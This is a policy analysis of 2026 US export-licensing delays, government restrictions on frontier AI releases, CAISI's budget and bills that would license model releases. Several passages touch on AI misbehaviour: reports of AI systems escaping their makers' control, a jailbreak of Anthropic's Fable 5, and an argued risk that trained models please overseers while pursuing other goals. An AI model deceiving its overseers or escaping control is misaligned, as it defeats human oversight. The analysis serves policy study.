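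Several companies in the CSIS survey thought that in early 2026 the bureau was still holding Chinese applications at the last stage until its leaders settled their policy. If so, extra licensing officers would have moved those applications to that stage sooner without getting them approved.

Bloomberg's sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, added another stage by insisting on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, although the bureau handles more than a hundred a day and his predecessors rarely dealt with individual cases. They said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also often demanded the final word. The person familiar with the bureau denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that closer control had not caused a backlog. The arrangement resembles the rule that sent wind and solar decisions to the Interior Secretary's office, but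 Kessler has software that lets him check licences quickly.

The bureau has not published waiting times by cause, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Harder cases are the most likely explanation for the rise up to 2024. After that, the departures, the shutdown, the pauses and the personal reviews overlapped.

### Whether officials wanted the delay

Officials clearly intended stricter reviews, and the early pause was deliberate. The bureau's report for 2025 lists an end to "rubber-stamping" among its achievements. According to the report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist, while the bureau granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The Biden figure presumably covers four years, which would average nearly 400 licences every nine months.

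There is little sign that anyone cut the licensing staff to slow exports. President Trump wanted to sell more American AI chips abroad, and the delays hindered that. Kessler told employees in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing, and some reportedly groaned.

The bureau's budget requests suggest that its leaders did not see slow licensing as their most urgent problem. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) asked for 370 more posts in enforcement but only 38 in the licensing unit, and even those 38 specialists would mainly support enforcement. Someone who wanted a slow licensing office could welcome such a budget without arguing for delay, because catching smugglers is a popular reason to spend the money on enforcement instead.

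### Exporters look for help, and Congress wants two things

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained to the Commerce Department that the delays worked against the administration's own goals. Bloomberg's sources said that when companies raised the problem with Kessler, he told them to call him to get a licence approved. Forty per cent of companies in the CSIS survey had hired consultants or lawyers to help, and several had chosen law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. This favours large companies. BIS also has a formal priority system for emergencies. During one lapse in government funding, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it prioritised applications that were urgent for national security or the safety of life and property.

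A law of August 2025 requires the Department of Commerce to report to Congress each year on licence applications that involve blacklisted companies (Akin, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025). One trade lawyer expected this to lengthen reviews at first, because officials would examine the reported cases more closely, but thought it might later help the bureau get more money (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A House bill would require quarterly figures, including the number of applications on hold (Congress Docket). A bipartisan Senate bill would increase funding and set up new technical advisory committees (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, 2026).

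Many of the same legislators also want tighter controls. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler to complain that the bureau had slowed licensing "to a trickle" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also objected that it had blacklisted too few companies and let the Emirates have AI chips too easily. At Kessler's hearing that month, members of both parties pressed him about gaps in enforcement, according to Legis1.

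Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, mostly for enforcement. The administration then sought another $215 million for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes a total of $414.2 million, without dividing it between licensing and enforcement.

### Presidential deals and general rules

The largest chip companies could appeal to the president. The Wire China (2025) reported that some officials thought Trump's deals with Nvidia and AMD over sales to China resulted from a policy vacuum, since the White House had lost many of the experts who used to guide export controls.

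The White House cleared exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers, but by April 2026 Nvidia had not sold any there, and Tom's Hardware blamed delays at BIS. In July Kessler confirmed that some H200s had gone to Chinese companies, though in "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Records that a House committee released in November show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Licences were therefore not the only obstacle, and the Chinese government had been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia chips.

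The administration has also exempted some buyers from licensing. According to Warren's letter, a rule change gave G42, an Emirati AI company, access to advanced chips without a licence. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules. American cloud companies can therefore keep supplying their own data centres in those countries, while local competitors must wait for licences.

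The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to control chip exports worldwide. The administration had announced the repeal in May 2025, so exporters waited 18 months for the formal change.

### Whether buyers went elsewhere

More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of licensing delays, and a similar share had lost customers to foreign competitors. About 88 per cent said competitors abroad made comparable products. Most respondents who knew about licensing in allied countries said it took 60 days or less. The US-China Business Council (2026) also found in its yearly member survey that a growing share of companies were losing sales because of export controls.

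Zheng reports that 73 per cent of surveyed companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays. This may mean just eight companies out of eleven, since that figure and the others in the same part of the survey all match fractions of eleven. The respondents also came from several industries, including energy and healthcare. Many industrial products are easier to replace than Nvidia's best chips, which have few equals.

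Buyers of AI chips had other options, though. In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. American companies may have been selling to such subsidiaries without one for more than a year, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). Chinese companies could also rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of importing chips. The November rule restricts chip exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power.

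## United States review of frontier models before release in 2026

No federal law requires an American company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. But in June 2026, the Trump administration forced one company's newest models off the market and persuaded another company to delay a public launch. Published accounts mostly attribute these interventions to decisions by political appointees, not to overworked testers at CAISI, the government's testing centre for such models. CAISI was short of money and lost two directors during the year.

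### Voluntary testing and the June order

Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024. Other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, bringing the total to five, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The agreements were voluntary. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in early May that the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove their models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug".

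President Trump declined to sign an order that gave the government 90 days for each review of a frontier model. On 2 June he signed a milder version that cut this to 30 days. It called for a "voluntary framework" for the reviews and a clearinghouse where companies could share information about software flaws, as Just Security explains. The drafters added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

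A critic whose comments appear in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, still thought the order was preparing the ground for licensing. The critic also objected to officials classifying the details of the review, because most AI company employees lack security clearance and could not find out how it worked.

### The government restricts Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, three days earlier, according to its announcement. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice it suspended access worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way.

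Sexton reports that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and had alerted officials who took no part in the earlier safety tests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the company was apparently Amazon. The government later lifted the controls but, as of Sexton's August memo, had not explained why or described any changes that made the models safe.

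OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the change to pressure from the administration. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

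### Unpublished rules and a voluntary accord

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Several senators had already written to the administration asking for details.

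In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check that they did, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. (This account keeps the older name, which most of the sources use.)

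The White House has since set up a task force called the SI Force, after "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Whether this amounts to a licence

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can use it. The government had just shut off a competitor's models when it asked OpenAI for a limited launch, so OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional.

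Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they should count as one opinion. But Transformer's writers reached a similar view within days of the Fable directive. They called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials had acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for danger. In December Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

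Just Security's article argues the other side, pointing out that the order's main provisions call the arrangements voluntary and that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute. If officials tried anyway, courts would soon stop them.

Export controls rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It exempts most export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which wind and solar developers used to challenge the Interior Department. A company could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it would be taking a considerable risk because its models could be unavailable while the case continued.

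The claim that GPT-5.6 needed a de facto licence is fairly persuasive, because OpenAI held the model back until officials agreed. It is less certain that every developer now needs permission, since the best-documented evidence is two episodes in one month.

Developers may still legally release a model unless the government acts to stop them, and the Commerce Department needs very few people to send a directive. Cutting CAISI's budget to slow AI would not remove the administration's power to block a model or require any developer to wait.

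### CAISI's budget and staff

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Sexton puts it at $15 million. The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated in May what the centre would need. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and IFP added half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so the smaller figure was the better guide by November.

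That is about one-eighth of what the United Kingdom spends on its equivalent, the AI Security Institute. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited programme and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The limited programme would include basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

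IFP's method also gives a rough idea of how many people each budget would support. It puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year and adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that total for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. Each employee therefore adds

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

to the yearly budget.

| Budget | Amount per year | Approximate staff at IFP's rates |
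|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| The same, with half of the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million | 44 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's estimate for the full programme | $84 million | 185 |
| June draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million | 220 |

These are estimates of how many employees the money could pay for, not counts of actual staff. IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. CAISI may also have unfilled jobs, since several people have left. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since.

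For comparison, the European Union has 36 people in the unit that enforces its rules on general-purpose models. An office with 22 staff could probably test some models from five developers, but it would struggle to design new tests as well. IFP expects the full programme to spend $24.6 million a year on designing tests and standards and $13.7 million on running the tests and monitoring the field. It thinks many tests would last for years, so some of the designers could later switch to running them.

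### Who wants CAISI to have more money

OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, is among those asking for a bigger centre, and its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) makes a stronger CAISI one of the three parts of its plan. Under the plan, federal rules would override state laws on frontier AI. Khan warns that companies would face neither state nor federal rules if Congress blocked the state laws before CAISI was ready. OpenAI may therefore want a stronger CAISI because the case for removing the state laws is better if CAISI looks capable of replacing them. A developer might also prefer a skilled tester to an unexpected order from the Commerce Department.

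Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative group, both want at least $100 million a year. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the cost of IFP's limited programme. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before April, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models with much greater hacking ability.

In late June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish CAISI permanently and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts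 CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

Appropriators would still have to provide the $20 million, and the current stopgap funding measure would normally keep CAISI at last year's level. The office could therefore end up with too little money even if everyone involved wants it to have more.

The administration could find money for CAISI elsewhere. NIST has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and IFP estimates that managers can redirect roughly 70 per cent of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could lend staff or pay CAISI for evaluations. If members of Congress wanted to keep CAISI weak, they would need a rider that covered all of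 these sources. They have not needed one so far, because the department has apparently left the centre's budget at about $10 million without being forced to.

Some critics worried more about CAISI's independence than its size. They told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

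### Whether any release waited for testers

No published account attributes either of the June restrictions to a shortage of testers. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted, so it was not waiting in a queue for testing, and Sexton writes that the directive was not based on any systematic evaluation. OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do before they asked for a limited launch. Officials may have spent some of the next twelve days testing it, but neither side has published an explanation. The clearance came well within the 30 days the executive order allows for a review.

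Politics may have affected which company faced an order, as well as the timing. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but faced no similar order, and asks whether officials were inclined to punish Anthropic, which had been in a legal dispute with the Defense Department since February. The dispute is a possible motive, but the reported jailbreak could also explain the different treatment.

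Underfunding CAISI may have made the government's decisions more abrupt, rather than making developers wait for review. When Anthropic and OpenAI released their new hacking-capable models in April, the White House had to assemble a task force in a hurry, according to IFP. Weeks later, the agency that helps protect the country's critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still lacked access to Anthropic's model. A larger CAISI might have been able to check the jailbreak report within days and recommend something less drastic than cutting off every user.

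### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace these improvised arrangements with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the bills would work very differently from one another if that regulator had no money.

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the bills that would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Private organisations would do the testing.

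Representative Lori Trahan's current FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and uses private testers. Under the July version, which she sponsored with Obernolte, developers would pay those testers. Sexton complains that the July version never required anyone to decide whether a model should reach the public. Under that version, a model would go on sale unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

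The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors have not yet introduced. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties but does not mention fees or a deadline for the evaluators.

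| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval needed before release? | Yes | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Models must meet federal standards, and the government can block them |
| Who pays for testing? | Probably developers, who would use private testers | Developers | Probably taxpayers, unless the sponsors add fees |
| Is there a deadline for a decision? | None reported | None needed for a release | None reported |
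| What if the office does nothing? | The release waits, unless the law sets a deadline after which it can proceed | The release goes ahead | Probably goes ahead, unless testing must come first |

The last row matters most to anyone hoping to slow frontier AI by underfunding an agency. Only the MONITOR Act clearly resembles a law under which that could work, and it would not work if a clause treated the agency's silence as approval. The effect of the SAFE AI Act, like that of the Department of Energy bill discussed earlier, would depend on whether developers had to complete a government test or only cooperate with one.

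The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. People who want slower AI could support such limits openly, but CAISI would then need enough experts to set the limits and notice when a company exceeded them. Underfunding CAISI would undermine the one provision that directly serves their aim.

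Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. The delay would give Congress time to fund the evaluators, but the leading models would change several times in the meantime.

None of the three bills is likely to become law this year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues expect more hearings on AI after Democrats take control in January. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

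### An office created in one line

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position it created in a single line among the definitions. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill authorised no money for the office, gave it no special power to hire experts and let it charge only very limited fees.

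The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write most of the regulations, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing private testers and a system for reporting accidents. The office would also have had to read the reports and advise the Commerce Secretary on emergency orders. It could have reduced its workload by raising the computing threshold for a frontier model, but could not have lowered the threshold to cover more models.

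An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, was much more generous. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it would have given these duties to CAISI, moved the centre out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year. The LessWrong post adds that the draft would have let CAISI pay experts above the normal federal scale.

There is no sign that the sponsors dropped the money to cause delay. Obernolte had asked for $100 million for CAISI only four weeks before he introduced the July bill, and the LessWrong author expected revisions because the text still had obvious drafting errors. A deliberate cut would have delayed the rules and left the accident reports unread, but it would not have held up releases, since developers did not need the office's approval under this bill.

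### Auditors that developers pay

Developers can get around a shortage of government staff by paying private testing firms to add teams. In the queueing model above, this raises the number of reviews the system can finish in a year, even if Congress appropriates no more money.

The sponsors see this as an advantage. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued in answers to questions about the June draft that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Sexton adds that they might keep politics out of safety decisions. But auditors who depend on AI companies for their income may be reluctant to fail a model, and Sexton warns that poorly designed rules could turn them into rubber stamps. Private auditors would also find it harder than government staff to get classified information about threats.

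Khan is unsure whether private testing would be quicker. The industry would have to build a network of qualified assessors from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to test their models faster and more independently.

A small government office could still cause delays by failing to license the auditors. If the MONITOR Act required a report from a licensed auditor and the office had licensed none, every developer would have to wait, however much it was willing to pay. European makers of medical devices had a similar problem when too few notified bodies qualified under the new rules. But licensing three or four firms would take far less work than testing every new model, so a few staff could remove most of the obstacle. Those firms could then use developers' money to expand.

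The office would also have to check the auditors' work. The July FRONTIER bill required the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on when an auditor should lose its licence. It also required an auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. These protections depend on having staff who can investigate a complaint or understand a warning. With too few such staff, developers could still get their reports on time, but the reports would be less trustworthy.

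The White House's deadline of 31 December will be an early test of private auditing. No federal law yet defines who is qualified to audit a frontier model, so developers will choose their own auditors before the government has a system for licensing them.

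## Whether a thinly funded licensing office would slow frontier AI

If Congress passed a law like the MONITOR Act, which would make developers wait for approval before release, but gave the licensing office too little money to keep up, the public would probably get new American models some months late. AI development itself would slow much less, because developers could keep training new models and using them internally.

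### What delay could achieve

A few extra months can help safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI ran extra evaluations and decided a model at this level needed stronger safeguards. A compulsory wait would give developers more time for such work and give banks and hospitals longer to secure their systems before criminals could try the model.

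A late release also costs the developer money. Frontier companies sell access to their models and spend much of the income on training the next ones, so a company that earns less from one model may have to make the next one smaller or train it later.

Supporters of delay would also have a political advantage. Once the prohibition was in force, they would need no further vote, while developers would need Congress to raise the budget or change the law, and Congress often fails to pass even ordinary spending bills on time. But legislators can move quickly when an industry is in trouble, as EU legislators did in 2023 when they gave medical device makers more time to comply with new rules.

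Overcautious regulators may suit people who fear extinction, because an office that approves almost nothing will rarely approve a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, argues that regulation predictably prevents good things along with bad ones. Its main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it credits with preventing major accidents since 1975 and also with preventing new plants until 2023. This overstates the record, since Three Mile Island had a partial meltdown in 1979 and several plants already under construction opened later.

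### Developers could keep training and using their models

A developer needs a release licence only when it wants to offer a model to the public, and by then its employees may have been using the model for months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage before external deployment.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call internal use "upstream" of release, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. OpenAI's goals included an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Executives have reasons to exaggerate, and Amodei's figure is a share of the code, not of all the work. But a developer waiting for a licence to release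 a new model would still get most of the model's help with research. It could also run more experiments on the chips it had set aside for the model's customers.

Internal models also tend to have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that some internal systems can change the company's code or start training runs. A release licence would not cover these systems, but someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has at least as much reason to worry about them as about the public versions.

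A licence to train would reach further because it could stop a developer from building the model at all, but it would be harder to enforce. Everyone, including competitors, can see a new product, but Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and an AI office without money could not do anything similar. It could look for large data centres in satellite images, as the research group Epoch AI did with a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, but the images would not show what the chips are computing.

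Companies can also keep adjusting an internal model indefinitely, so it is often unclear when one training run ends and another begins. California and New York already require summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the key word "extensively" or provides a way to verify the summaries independently. If the agency licensing training runs had almost no staff, the developers' own lawyers would settle many such questions.

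Large companies would probably obey a clear ban on big training runs, if only because so many employees could report a violation. An unfunded training licence is therefore the version of the strategy most likely to slow frontier AI in the United States. It would also provoke the most opposition, because developers would lose their future models as well as some sales.

### A larger jump when the delay ends

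A steady delay does not by itself make releases more abrupt. If every model waits nine months, the public gets the same models at the same intervals, nine months later. After the initial gap, each model improves on the last by about as much as before.

The danger comes when a blocked office suddenly starts approving models. Suppose the office approves nothing for nine months, then Congress gives in and funds it. A developer that finishes a better model every three months would have about three waiting, with little reason to release the older ones first. The public would get nine months of progress at once. Developers in a slow queue might cause similar jumps by withdrawing old applications and submitting their latest models instead. Most outside researchers and companies would have had no chance to find the new models' weaknesses or adapt to them gradually.

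A ban on training could cause a jump in another way, because chips would keep improving and accumulating during it. Participants in the 2023 debate called this a compute overhang. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If the total grows at the same rate, developers would have 17 per cent more computing power after a two-month ban and twice as much after nine months. The increases might be smaller, because developers would presumably order fewer chips if they expected a long ban.

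### How quickly Chinese models could catch up

American horse dealers had to drive to Canada or Mexico to avoid the inspection rider, and embryo companies have had to look for a willing country, but an AI customer can download one of the many open-weight models released by Chinese developers. Anyone can copy, run and modify the trained parameters of these models.

A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that they used the models for customer assistance, coding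 and taking inventory. Their choice suggests that switching is fairly easy, but it does not prove that a delay would make others follow, because these companies switched when they could also buy the latest American models.

The effect of a delay depends on how far behind the Chinese models are, and estimates vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked for the first public closed model to reach it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the gap on its own general index had averaged four months since January.

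The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between an OpenAI model from March (157) and another from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores on the index rest on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

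Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, even unintentionally, so the larger figure may better reflect the gap in general ability.

If licensing delays every new American model by *w* months and Chinese developers keep up their present pace, today's gap of *g* months becomes *g* − *w*. The table compares waits of two and nine months. In the queueing model above, an office that receives 24 applications a year has an average wait of two months if it can finish 30 a year, and nine months if it can finish a little over 25.

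| Measure | Gap today | Best public American model after a two-month wait | After a nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | 3 months | 1 month ahead | 6 months behind |
| General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 2 months ahead | 5 months behind |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7 months | 2–5 months ahead | 2–5 months behind |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | 4–5 months ahead | 2–3 months behind |
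| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 6–8 months ahead | About level |

American models would still lead on every measure after the short wait, but would lose their lead on nearly all of them after the long one. The gap between American and Chinese models could also change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

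On Raschka's measure, an American developer has about three months to sell a model before a free rival matches it. A two-month wait for a license would reduce that to one month, so even a modest delay could cost the developer a lot of revenue. But many customers would still pay for reliability or support after that, and investors might keep funding training even if revenue fell. Some of the lost sales would go to companies that host Chinese models, which most supporters of slower AI would not want.

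### What the example leaves out

Delaying American releases might also slow Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. They could not do this to a model still waiting for its licence. If American developers had a three-month lead and waited nine months for a licence, the best public American model would stay ahead only if the Chinese developers were delayed by more than six months. That seems unlikely unless they depend very heavily on copying.

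They also have far fewer chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Cottier and Bye estimate that the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026). A developer with few chips may be able to match a known model fairly cheaply but struggle to go beyond it. The long Chinese leads in the table's last column are therefore probably too large.

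The comparison covers only models the public can use. American developers would still have better ones in house, and Raschka notes that they may reach a given score privately before they release a model.

Moving an American laboratory abroad would be slow and expensive because the company would need new data centres, a large supply of electricity and researchers willing to emigrate. It would still need a licence to sell in the United States if the law covered every model offered there. A developer might find it easier to stay in the United States and release its new models only in other countries. Congress could forbid that too, but if the law covered only domestic releases, Americans would have to wait for models that people abroad could already use.

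### Belrose's argument against a pause

In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. She thought alignment researchers needed advanced models to test their ideas, and that theoretical work from before such models existed had led to dead ends. She also argued that a pause would push development into countries with looser rules or into illegal laboratories, while legal laboratories looked for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. She expected political pressure to end the pause abruptly as other countries caught up, and better hardware to then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

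Belrose was discussing a halt to training beyond GPT-4's level, so her argument applies only partly to a release licence. Under a licence, researchers at the leading companies could still use their newest models, while those at universities and small non-profits would have to work with older or Chinese models. Her warning about an abrupt end applies well to an underfunded office, because pressure to fund the office or repeal the licence requirement would grow as the backlog of applications grew.

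Other participants disagreed about how much Belrose's evidence proved. Daniel Filan replied that some early theoretical work had been right and had anticipated the direction of modern research. Belrose took the good behaviour of language models as a sign that alignment was going well, but Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes thought the training behind it might produce systems that pleased the people in charge while pursuing other goals. If so, tests on current models could be falsely reassuring. Astral Codex Ten reports that the dispute remained unresolved.

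Belrose also thought that most treaties of this kind fail, and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none so far had led to tyranny. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, argued that the spread of nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible. Manheim pointed to treaties that had limited nuclear weapons and to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, but Monroe convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had previously argued. Manheim's examples suggest that governments can restrict a technology together, but a backlog at an American licensing office would not commit China to anything.

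Some participants favoured a short pause just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most useful models to study. It should last no longer than the lead over less careful rivals. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a two-year lead allows a pause of just under two years. By the same reasoning, today's lead would allow about three months on Raschka's general measure and six or seven months in cybersecurity. An underfunded office could not aim for a pause of either length, because its delays would be hard to control and could take years to build up. The longest waits might therefore come well after a pause would have helped most.

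### Losing the people who find dangerous behaviour

The specialists who could clear the licensing queue would also find out what the models can do. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. A larger staff could test more models, including foreign ones that no American licence would hold back. If appropriators cut the testing staff, officials would know less about both American and foreign models.

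Foreign open-weight models can already do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hazardous cyber and biology tasks in a safety test. Users who turned to such a model while waiting for an American one would often get weaker safeguards. The best closed models remain months ahead, however, and defenders can use those months to repair their software. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argues that the advance of open models has made the dispute over Anthropic's restricted model largely irrelevant.

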